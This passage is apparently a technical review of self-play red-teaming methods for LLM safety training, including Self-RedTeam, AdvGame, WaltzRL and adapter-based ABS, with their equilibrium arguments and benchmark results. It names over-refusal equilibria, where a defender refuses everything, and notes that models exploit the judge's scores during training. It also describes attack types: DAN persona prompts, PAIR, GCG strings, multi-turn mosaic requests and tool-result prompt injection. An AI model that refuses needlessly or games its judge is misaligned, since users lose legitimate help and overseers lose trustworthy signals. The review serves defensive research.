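$\varepsilon_A$ is the harder of the two to measure because it is the most that any attacker could gain over all possible prompts. If a particular red team finds nothing, $\varepsilon_A$ may be small, or the red team may have missed something.

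Natasha Jaques, a senior author on the Self-RedTeam paper, said in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that the game is "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model". She made the guarantee conditional on reaching the equilibrium, but most of the difficulty lies in that condition. Proving that a trained pair is at an equilibrium requires showing that no prompt scores below the equilibrium value. If that value is at least 0, that proof already shows that every prompt scores at least 0, without using the theorem. The theorem is a reason to think that the training has a sensible target, but it does not make a finished model easier to certify.

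The results so far fit this reading. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's harmlessness rate against its own attacker stabilises near 100% during training, which they take as a sign that training is approaching the region the theorem describes. But after self-play, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies to 37% of the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 74%. The rate near 100% is an average against one attacker, so it gives little information about $\varepsilon_A$.

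### Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium

A defender can satisfy the theorem and still be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that in one equilibrium of the simple game, the defender refuses every prompt. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts to which no safe reply scores above 0, the defender cannot do better than refuse. And because every prompt scores 0 against a defender that always refuses, the attacker cannot do better by sending different prompts.

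La Malfa and colleagues call the defender at the other extreme an oracle, which gives the best safe reply to every prompt. The attacker's best response is again to send only malicious prompts, because any other prompt would earn the oracle a positive score. The oracle then earns the same score as the defender that always refuses, since the two differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends. The same is true of defenders in between, such as one that refuses every question about chemistry and is otherwise an oracle. Because all these defenders earn the same score, a developer who knows only that training has reached an equilibrium cannot tell whether the model is useful.

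Occasional harmless prompts give the defender little incentive to stop refusing everything. La Malfa and colleagues prove that the average score changes by at most $2d$ when the attacker's distribution over prompts shifts by $d$ in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of prompts. If the attacker switches from purely malicious prompts to sending harmless ones 2% of the time, the defender can gain at most 0.04 by no longer refusing everything. Training could easily miss a gain this small.

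Self-RedTeam protects against this outcome mainly by including harmless seeds and penalizing refusals of harmless prompts. With equal weights, refusing everything then earns half as much as judging every prompt correctly, so it is no longer an equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their model "without loss of generality", but the seeds remove the equilibrium they object to. Their objection therefore holds for the game in the theorem but is much weaker for the game that Liu and colleagues train on. Jaques gives a similar answer in her talk and adds that refusals rose by only 5%.

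The penalty does not always prevent over-refusal. Before self-play, Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.4% of a set of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. After self-play without hidden reasoning, it answered only 52.8%, while a version with hidden reasoning and the added fine-tuning answered 93.6%. The game's payoff was the same in both cases, so training can evidently move a model much closer to always refusing even when always refusing is not an equilibrium.

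A developer could also change the reward so that a bare refusal is never the best reply. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 goes in this direction. Suppose every prompt, even a malicious one, has a safe reply worth at least some $v>0$, and the defender can find these replies. The value of the game is then at least $v$, and by the attacker's half of the proof, no prompt can average less than $v$ at equilibrium. A defender that always refused even one prompt would score 0 on it, so it could not be part of an equilibrium. The judge would have to distinguish a useful alternative from a refusal padded with polite advice, which is harder than detecting harm.

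### Requests split over several turns

The problem also arises in conversations with several turns. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies mosaic attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look innocent separately. In the paper's game, the defender earns −1 if the whole conversation adds up to harm and 0 otherwise. This payoff excludes helpfulness, which is measured separately.

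They assume that a conversation in which the defender refuses every turn is never harmful. Refusing everything then earns the defender 0, the highest payoff available, against any attacker. By their Proposition 6.1, always refusing is therefore optimal, the value of the game is 0, and the strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker. The single-turn result required the attacker to avoid harmless prompts, but this one doesn't, because the defender cannot earn anything by being helpful.

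Their alternative is to make safety a condition and maximise helpfulness among the defenders that meet it:

$$\max_{\sigma_D}\;\min_{\omega\in\Omega_{\text{ben}}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[B(\tau,\omega)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[\mathrm{Fail}_{\omega'}(\tau)=1\big]=0\;\text{ for every attacker and every malicious aim }\omega'.$$

Here $\sigma_D$ is the defender's strategy, $\tau$ is the conversation, $\Omega_{\text{ben}}$ is the set of harmless purposes a user might have, and $B$ measures helpfulness between 0 and 1. $\mathrm{Fail}_{\omega'}$ equals 1 when the conversation achieves the malicious aim $\omega'$. Refusing everything meets the condition but has helpfulness 0, so it ranks below any safe defender that gives some help for every harmless purpose. The developer no longer has to choose a weight for refusals, but no amount of helpfulness can make up for even a tiny chance of failure.

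Such a defender may not exist if its memory is too short. Suppose answering the same question completes a harmless project in one conversation and a harmful plan in another. A defender that sees only the current message cannot tell the conversations apart, so it must refuse in both to have zero failures. If every useful conversation includes such a question, the worst-case helpfulness is 0 again. Showing the defender a fixed number of recent prompts does not always solve the problem, because the prompt that distinguishes the conversations may have come earlier.

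*Reflections and Fragments* proposes a "watchman", a record that the system updates at every turn and that tracks whether a substantive answer would now be dangerous. With a perfect record, a defender can have zero failures and still be helpful if harmless users never need an answer when answering is dangerous, and if one answer can serve all harmless users with the same current message and record. Under stronger assumptions, a defender that refuses exactly when the record indicates danger is the best solution to the constrained problem.

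For an imperfect record, let $\delta$ be the highest probability, over all dangerous points in any conversation, that the record marks the point as safe. The chance of failure over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$, so a $\delta$ of 1% allows up to a 10% chance of failure over ten turns. If helpfulness adds up turn by turn, false alarms reduce it by at most their own worst-case rate. A developer cannot estimate $\delta$ from average accuracy. In one example from the paper, a monitor calls every conversation safe and is tested on a sample in which only a tiny fraction are dangerous. Its error rate equals that fraction, but an attacker who chooses the dangerous conversation succeeds every time.

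The paper's self-play experiments did not come close to meeting the condition. Training lowered the attack success rate against the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 15.4% to 7.3% on WildJailbreak requests that an attacker spread over several turns, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For Gemma4-26B-A4B, another open model, attack success fell from 42.1% to 36.2% and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

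## Whether the attacker and the defender have opposite interests

The proof that a defender at equilibrium is safe assumes that the attacker would switch to any prompt on which the defender scores worse. An attacker with a different aim might not choose such a prompt, and the defender could then fail on it even at an equilibrium. A zero-sum payoff rules this out, but researchers disagree about whether it describes red-teaming well enough to use in training.

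In a zero-sum game, a defender that plays an equilibrium strategy earns at least its equilibrium payoff against any attacker. All equilibria have the same value, so they are interchangeable, meaning that a defender strategy from one and an attacker strategy from another also form an equilibrium. A developer therefore does not need to know which equilibrium the attacker is approaching.

In fictitious play, a classical model of learning, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game that is not zero-sum, in which the averages cycle forever.

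*DACE* (2026) keeps a zero-sum reward for whether an attack worked, and attributes disappointing results to the training. Attackers settle on a few high-scoring types of attack and defenders forget how to handle old ones, so *DACE* adds a diversity reward for the attacker and replays earlier attacks to the defender. The diversity reward stops the two players' total rewards from summing to zero, as do the format and revision terms in Self-RedTeam, but the contest over each reply remains zero-sum.

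### Losses that are not the attacker's gain

Someone who wants forbidden help gains nothing when a model writes nonsense or refuses a harmless request, though the developer counts both as failures. The two sides can also both succeed or both fail. *CoER* (2026) models prompt injection against an agent that uses tools, with an attacker that can only place text in what certain tools return. The agent may complete the user's task and also follow the attacker's instructions, or it may do neither. Because the payoffs don't add up to a constant, *CoER* treats the game as general-sum, meaning that the players' interests may conflict, coincide or do some of each. OpenAI's GPT-Red also gives the two sides different rewards.

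An attacker that gains whatever the defender loses can also gain from the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly marks a safe reply as harmful, the attacker learns to repeat the prompt that caused the error, and the defender learns to avoid the safe reply. Giving the attacker a separate objective does not remove this problem if the same judge scores that objective.

A related argument comes from work on image classifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that gradient methods cannot directly optimize a classifier's error, because each answer is either right or wrong. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute. If the substitute is never smaller than the true error, a defender that lowers it also limits the error, but an attacker can raise it without causing more mistakes. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and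 colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual substitute voids the guarantees on robustness, and it gives each player its own objective. This result does not carry over directly to language models, because reinforcement learning can use all-or-nothing rewards. But the judge's score is also a substitute for real harm, and an attacker may be able to raise the score without causing harm.

### AdvGame

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, turned these objections into a training method called AdvGame, which first appeared in December 2025. The attacker $\rho$ and the defender $\pi$ are separate models, partly because a model able to write harmful attacks would, in their view, be an unsafe defender. The attacker receives a seed $s$ of class $c$, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it as a prompt $x$. The defender sees only $x$ and replies with $y$.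 They maximise, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{att}}-\beta\log\frac{\rho(x\mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c,s)}\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{def}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The second term in each objective is a drift penalty like the one in Self-RedTeam.

The defender earns its reward for complying on harmless seeds and for deflecting on harmful ones, where deflecting means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information. The attacker earns its reward when the defender does the opposite, complying on harmful seeds or deflecting on harmless ones. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection, so the attacker gains little by provoking it. In a zero-sum version of this game, the attacker would gain a lot from gibberish, and Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy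 and leaves the defender weak.

Their argument applies to training, not to the equilibrium, since a defender playing a best response would not write gibberish. It also applies less well to Self-RedTeam than to a setup whose judge grades quality, because Self-RedTeam's classifier would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. With equal weights, the Self-RedTeam attacker would then receive 0 when the defender answers a harmful prompt with gibberish and −2 when it answers a harmless one that way, compared with +2 for obtaining harmful help.

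Under the deflection criterion in the judge's instructions, a refusal scores 3 to 5 out of 10 and an excellent deflection scores 8 to 10. Refusing everything is therefore not the best policy for a defender that can learn to deflect well, even if every prompt is malicious.

### Learning from comparisons

AdvGame's main versions learn from pairwise comparisons instead of numerical rewards. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and a judge checks whether each is faithful to the seed's meaning. A faithful prompt always beats an unfaithful one, and the program skips the seed if both are unfaithful. The defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt, and the judge picks the better one. If both prompts are faithful, the judge then compares them by their winning replies, using the attacker's criterion. Because this comparison uses only the better replies, the attacker trains against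 a slightly better defender than the current one.

The first version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which assumes that every reply has a hidden reward $R$ and that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(R(y)-R(y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a winning reply $y_w$ and a losing reply $y_l$, let

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

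$\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the defender towards the winning reply. The defender minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. The attacker minimises the same expression with prompts in place of replies. A second version, IPO-MD, does not use the hidden reward. It uses a squared loss, whose standard form is $(\Delta-1/(2\beta))^2$, which pulls $\Delta$ towards a finite target.

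In both versions, copies of the attacker and defender with averaged weights write the prompts and replies used in training. These copies change more smoothly than the models being trained, and they serve as the final models when training ends.

Paulus and colleagues say that language models compare two answers more reliably than they score one. The sample instructions they publish still ask the judge to score each reply from 0 to 10, but show it two replies together. When the judge scored each reply separately, attack success against Qwen2.5-7B rose from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench, a collection of stored attacks. Rewards during training had looked better with separate scoring, which Paulus and colleagues read as a sign that the models were exploiting the judge. They do not claim that comparisons are always better.

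Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that a writer could win comparisons by adding superficial features that the judge favours. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), earlier studies found that length and tone bias comparisons more than absolute scores, but that adversarial replies fool a judge more easily when it gives absolute scores.

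Comparisons are also unstable when the answers are similar in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, yet it still picked winners, and it often changed its choice when the comparison was repeated. AdvGame compares two replies from the same model, so many pairs are probably close in quality. Random errors should partly average out over many pairs, but a consistent preference for longer answers would not.

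### AdvGame's results

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak. The Llama attacker started from a copy without safety training because the ordinary model refused to write attacks. The table gives their results, in per cent, for the DPO version. DAN is a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, PAIR rewrites its attacks in response to the target's replies, and GCG searches for text strings that need not be readable. Arena-Hard measures how well a model answers difficult ordinary requests.

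| | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench, attack success** | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| **WildJailbreak, attack success** | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| **DAN, attack success** | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| **PAIR, attack success** | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
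| **GCG, attack success** | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| **Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered** | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| **Arena-Hard score** | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, and its Arena-Hard scores are higher on both models. It has no clear advantage against GCG, and on Llama it does worse against DAN. The Llama defender fails to answer about 30% of harmless prompts that look like attacks. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weak attacker, which produced too few convincing harmless prompts for the defender to train on.

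These results are weak evidence against zero-sum rewards, because AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several other ways. Its judges have 32 or 70 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for WildGuard. It allows up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, whereas Liu and colleagues used four GPUs of the same type for two to four hours. It also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, compares replies in pairs and averages weights. Paulus and colleagues do not report a run that changes only the attacker's payoff.

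Their closest comparison is a version of AdvGame with single scores and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method similar to the one in Self-RedTeam. On Qwen, HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time against this version, slightly less than the 16.8% against Self-RedTeam. The gap on WildJailbreak was larger, at 22.3% versus 41.1%. On Llama, this version resisted nearly every WildJailbreak attack but answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts.

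The DPO version without weight averaging kept the separate models, the general-sum payoffs and the paired comparisons, but attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak, both higher than for Self-RedTeam. The choice of payoffs alone therefore does not explain AdvGame's advantage. GRPO may also do better with other rewards. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses it with several finer-grained rewards for each side, and trains the attacker beforehand so that the defender does not dominate.

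### WaltzRL and cooperation

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the contest with cooperation. In its method, WaltzRL, one model talks to the user and a second gives it feedback. WaltzRL doesn't train an attacker, and its prompts come from fixed collections of jailbreaks and of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

The conversation model writes a first reply. The feedback model labels it as unsafe, as an over-refusal or as neither, and writes advice if it finds a problem. The conversation model then revises its reply, once at most in these experiments. A reply earns the conversation model $R_c=1$ if it is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model earns

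$$R_f=\alpha\,(R_c^{\text{after}}-R_c^{\text{before}})\,L+\lambda L+\gamma F,$$

where $L$ is 1 if its labels match those of a judge, $F$ is 1 if its output has the right format, and $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The feedback model therefore gains by turning a bad reply into a good one and loses by spoiling a good one.

The two rewards are compatible but not identical. Zhang and colleagues found that average attack success was 3.7% when they rewarded the feedback model for improving the reply and 8.4% when they rewarded it for the quality of the revised reply, though the second reward led to slightly fewer over-refusals. Rewarding improvement gives the feedback model no credit for replies that were already good, which may explain the lower attack success.

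Training has two stages because good first replies leave the feedback model few mistakes to learn from. In the first stage, the feedback model learns to label a frozen conversation model's replies and give it advice. In the second, both models train together, with $\lambda$ set to 0 so that the feedback model does not learn to label everything as fine.

Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, WaltzRL reduced average attack success on three datasets from 26.5% to 3.7%, and average over-refusal on two others from 25.7% to 7.6%. Training the conversation model alone with the same reward reduced attack success to 12.2% and over-refusal to 8.6%. Adding Llama Guard 4, a classifier that blocks unsafe content, to the model trained alone lowered attack success to 5.3% but raised over-refusal to 14.9%, because blocking can only add refusals, while feedback can also remove them. Feedback made of stock sentences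 based on the correct labels left over-refusal at 16.6%, so the content of the feedback matters too.

The developer deploys both models, so an attack has to get past both. The feedback model intervened on only 6.7% of the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval. The attack datasets were fixed, so the results do not show how well the two models would resist an attacker that learns to fool both. A developer could also treat the two cooperating models as a single defender and train them against an attacker in a zero-sum game.

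### What an equilibrium means without opposite payoffs

In a general-sum game, a Nash equilibrium still means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No other prompt would give the attacker a higher payoff, which is a useful limit if that payoff tracks real harm and is low at equilibrium. The defender can guarantee itself a certain payoff by refusing everything, but this does not limit the attacker's payoff. A different attacker could also send prompts that leave the defender with a lower payoff.

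Paulus and colleagues prove that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium, but for reasons that have little to do with worst-case safety. Once the prompt is known, the drift penalty gives the defender exactly one best distribution of replies:

$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The attacker then has a single best strategy against it. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, a reply whose reward is 1 lower becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the better one, but its probability never reaches zero.

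This proof also assumes that the defender knows the seed and whether it was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker's strategy produces that prompt from each kind, and the proof of uniqueness no longer applies.

In a small hypothetical game, the attacker sends either a plainly malicious request or a dual-use one, which also has legitimate uses. A strict defender refuses both, and a selective defender answers only the dual-use request. That answer gives the attacker 1 unit of help and initially lowers the defender's payoff by 1. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

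| Harm only | Malicious request | Dual-use request |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Selective** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |

The game is zero-sum with a value of 0, and the defender is strict in every equilibrium. Suppose the developer then adds 3 to the defender's payoff for answering the dual-use request, because many legitimate users make the same request.

| With helpfulness | Malicious request | Dual-use request |
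|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Selective** | 0, 0 | +2, +1 |

The game now has an equilibrium in which the attacker sends the dual-use request, the selective defender answers, and both gain. In another equilibrium, the attacker sends the malicious request to the strict defender and both get 0, so the game has no single value. The equilibria are also not interchangeable, because combining a strategy from one with a strategy from the other does not produce an equilibrium. An attacker sending the malicious request to the selective defender does better by switching to the dual-use request, and a strict defender facing the dual-use request does better by answering it. The selective defender's payoff of 2 is not guaranteed, since it gets 0 if the attacker sends the malicious request.

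The strict equilibrium disappears if the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker doesn't send. The result still depends on the developer's weights, because the defender would go back to refusing both requests if the bonus were below 1.

The developer could include the bonus and keep the game zero-sum by subtracting 3 from the attacker's payoff whenever the defender answers the dual-use request, which would leave the attacker with −2 and the defender with +2. At equilibrium the attacker would then send only malicious requests and stop sending the dual-use request, the only one that gets it any help. Useful and useless defenders both score 0 against malicious requests, which is the tie that La Malfa and colleagues describe.

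## One model in both roles or two separate models

Self-RedTeam trains one set of weights to attack and to defend, while AdvGame trains two models. Game theory assumes that players can change their strategies independently. Sharing weights departs from that assumption, and the plainest reason to do it is to save GPU memory. By a common rule of thumb, training with the Adam optimiser takes 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 GB before it processes any text, and a separate attacker of the same size would need another 128 GB. Liu and colleagues report that self-play with shared weights takes no more GPU memory than training the defender alone.

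Sharing weights might also keep the two sides matched in skill, which matters because a side that wins nearly every round earns the same reward for almost all its outputs and has little to learn from. However, two separate copies of the same model start out just as well matched. Shared weights also don't guarantee equal skill, since attacking and defending are different tasks. In Self-RedTeam, the defender did badly at first and caught up during training.

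A model that has learned to disguise harmful requests may also be better at recognising disguised ones, and with shared weights it would not have to learn this again as a defender. Paulus and colleagues separated the roles in AdvGame partly because they worried that skill at attacking would make a defender unsafe. Testing either view would require a comparison that changes only whether the roles share weights.

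### Opposite rewards in one network

A shared network receives opposite rewards for the same round, so Self-RedTeam standardises each role's advantages separately. Suppose one of four attacks succeeds, and each win is worth +2 and each loss −2. The table shows the resulting advantages, leaving out the drift penalty and the rewards for format and faithfulness.

| | Each failed attack | The successful attack |
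|---|---|---|
| **Attacker, roles pooled** | −1 | +1 |
| **Attacker, roles separate** | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| **Defender, roles pooled** | +1 | −1 |
| **Defender, roles separate** | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The payoffs are zero-sum, so the pooled mean is always zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The attacker's pooled advantages add up to −2, so on balance the update makes the model's attacks less likely. When each role is standardised separately, the attacker's advantages add up to zero, and the one successful attack counts three times as much as each failure. The difference grows as the defender improves. If one attack in 100 succeeds, its advantage is about +10 when the roles are separate and still +1 when they are pooled.

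### When the learning signal cancels

The learning signal disappears under one way of scoring self-play. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, trained models to solve zero-sum payoff tables like the two-by-two example. The model reads a table and writes one answer containing a strategy for each player. A developer might try to turn this into self-play by scoring each answer $y_k$ twice, with reward $r_k$ for the row player and $-r_k$ for the column player, and standardising all the rewards together.

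With $G$ answers there are $2G$ rewards. Their mean is zero, because each reward cancels its opposite, and their standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k^2}.$$

The advantages for answer $k$ are therefore $r_k/\sigma$ and $-r_k/\sigma$. Both multiply the gradient of the same answer's log-probability, so the answer's contribution to the update is

$$\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)-\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)=0.$$

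If two answers have row rewards of 0.1 and 0.7, the four rewards are 0.1, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One answer gets advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, and the other gets +1.4 and −1.4. Each answer's advantages cancel, so training makes neither answer more likely, although their rewards differ greatly. If every reward is zero, $\sigma$ is also zero, but there was no signal to lose. A drift penalty can still move the model, but only back towards its reference version. Nie and colleagues avoided the cancellation by giving each answer a single reward for how close its pair of strategies came to an equilibrium.

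The theorem does not apply to attackers and defenders with separate weights, or to Self-RedTeam, where the attacker writes a prompt and the defender writes a reply. Even if their advantages are equal and opposite, they multiply the gradients of different texts, which need not cancel. Standardising by role would not prevent the cancellation if both rewards belonged to the same answer. In the numerical case, the row advantages would become −1 and +1 and the column advantages +1 and −1, which sum to zero. The theorem therefore rules out one way of scoring self-play, but it does not show that sharing weights is a mistake.

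### The self-consistency argument

Partial cancellation is still possible with shared weights. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues argue that it weakens the attacker. For a prompt $y_A$ and a reply $y_D$ with score $r$, the combined update is the average of

$$r\,\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)}_{\text{defence}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)}_{\text{attack}}\Big).$$

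When the defender resists an attack and earns a positive score, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the prompt less likely. La Malfa and colleagues say this teaches the model to avoid prompts it already handles instead of finding stronger ones. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the prompt more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Because both changes act on the same parameters, La Malfa and colleagues expect the gradients to conflict and the model to settle on attacks that fit its own defences, an outcome they call self-consistency.

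These two cases do not depend on shared weights. An attacker with its own weights would also stop producing prompts that fail and repeat those that succeed, as an attacker should. La Malfa and colleagues also leave out the instructions that assign the model its role. With those instructions, the update changes how the model writes prompts as an attacker and how it answers them as a defender, and a large enough network can learn both.

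Their argument therefore depends on how much the two updates interfere. Let $g_A$ and $g_D$ be the gradients from the attacker's and the defender's own outputs, and let $J_A$ be the attacker's payoff against a fixed defender. After a small defender update of size $\eta$,

$$J_A(\theta+\eta g_D)\approx J_A(\theta)+\eta\,\langle g_A,g_D\rangle.$$

Training the defender makes the attacker worse at its own task if the inner product is negative, and improves both if it is positive. La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the exact negative of the defender's, for the same shared weights. Taken literally, this definition would make the full gradients exact opposites. But each role trains only on the text it wrote, so the interference could be anywhere from complete to none and has to be measured.

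### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play

The remedy that La Malfa and colleagues propose is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). It freezes the original model and trains a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, for each role. For a frozen weight matrix $W$, role $P$ uses

$$W_P=W+c\,B_PA_P,$$

where $c$ is a fixed scale and $A_P$ and $B_P$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000. The attacker's update changes only its own adapter and the defender's only its own. The two still affect each other through the prompts and replies they exchange, as they would in any game.

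ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's rewards, judge and source of seeds. La Malfa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and compared them with Self-RedTeam versions. The table gives the results as percentages. The first four measures are attack success rates, XSTest measures the percentage of harmless prompts the model answers, and the reasoning score is average accuracy on five ordinary benchmarks.

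| | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest answered | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3B: original** | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 96.0 | 74.5 |
| **3B: Self-RedTeam** | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| **3B: ABS** | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
| **7B: original** | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 91.2 | 85.0 |
| **7B: Self-RedTeam** | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 88.8 | 81.8 |
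| **7B: ABS** | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 88.4 | 84.7 |
| **14B: original** | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 98.4 | 87.4 |
| **14B: Self-RedTeam** | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| **14B: ABS** | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 | 87.4 |

La Malfa and colleagues report seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. ABS does better than Self-RedTeam on all seven at 3B parameters. At 7B, each method does better on three measures and they tie on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam does better on five.

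Gradient conflict could produce this pattern if larger networks have more capacity for two roles. But ABS also differs from Self-RedTeam in training small adapters instead of every weight. At 3B, Self-RedTeam lost 7 points of reasoning accuracy, so training every weight may have damaged the small model whether or not the roles conflicted. At 14B, the adapters may have been too small to match full-weight training. Comparing one adapter shared by both roles with two separate adapters would better distinguish these explanations.

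The size of ABS's advantage also depends on how well Self-RedTeam did in these tests. La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 94.9% to 88.5% at 3B, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a drop from 86.6% to 53.9%. The claim that ABS causes less over-refusal is also uncertain. At 7B, the main results show ABS answering 88.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, slightly fewer than Self-RedTeam, but a later breakdown in the same paper gives 91.5%.

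### What the adapters save

La Malfa and colleagues claim to be up to 100 times more parameter-efficient than full fine-tuning. For the 14B model, rank-16 adapters add 125 million parameters, or 0.9% of the model, which fits the claim. The saving is smaller for the 3B model, where the larger adapters add 3.3%.

They also claim in their conclusion that memory usage improves by up to two orders of magnitude, but this does not follow from the parameter count, because the GPU still has to hold the frozen model. Full training of a 14B model takes about 224 GB by the 16-byte rule. With ABS, the frozen weights take 28 GB at two bytes each and training the adapters adds a few more, so the total is roughly seven times smaller, before counting the memory for processing text. The adapters do not obviously save time. A complete 14B run with them took five hours on three H200 GPUs, longer than Liu and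 colleagues' runs usually took on four.

Training was also less stable. Some adapters began producing nonsense, such as a string of exclamation marks, and the larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this.

Separate adapters also let the developer leave the attacker's adapter out of the released model, whereas a shared-weight model keeps whatever it learned about writing attacks.

### Attackers and defenders from different runs

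La Malfa and colleagues compared the attackers directly by testing them against the original Qwen models on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. At 3B, the ABS attacker succeeded 35% of the time and the Self-RedTeam attacker 18%. At 7B, the rates were 24% and 9%. The attacker with separate adapters was therefore stronger at both sizes, even though the two defenders were about equally safe at 7B.

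They also matched each method's attacker with the other's defender. Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against ABS defenders 6% of the time at both sizes, while ABS attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive, but the two matches differ in both attacker and defender. At 7B, the ABS attacker was 2.7 times as successful as the Self-RedTeam attacker against the original model, and three times as successful in these matches. Most of the gap could therefore come from a stronger attacker rather than a weaker defender. With only 100 requests per match, a rate of 17% also has a margin of error of about 7 points.

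The attackers also wrote differently. At 3B, ABS attacks averaged 233 tokens, compared with 59 for Self-RedTeam, and repeated fewer phrases. La Malfa and colleagues think length and variety explain the higher success rates, though they did not test this by holding either fixed. At 14B, the average lengths were close, at 136 and 122 tokens. The larger ABS attackers also mostly stopped using the hidden reasoning step, which appeared in 19% of their attacks at 7B and 25% at 14B, compared with nearly all of Self-RedTeam's.

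### How large the gradient conflict is

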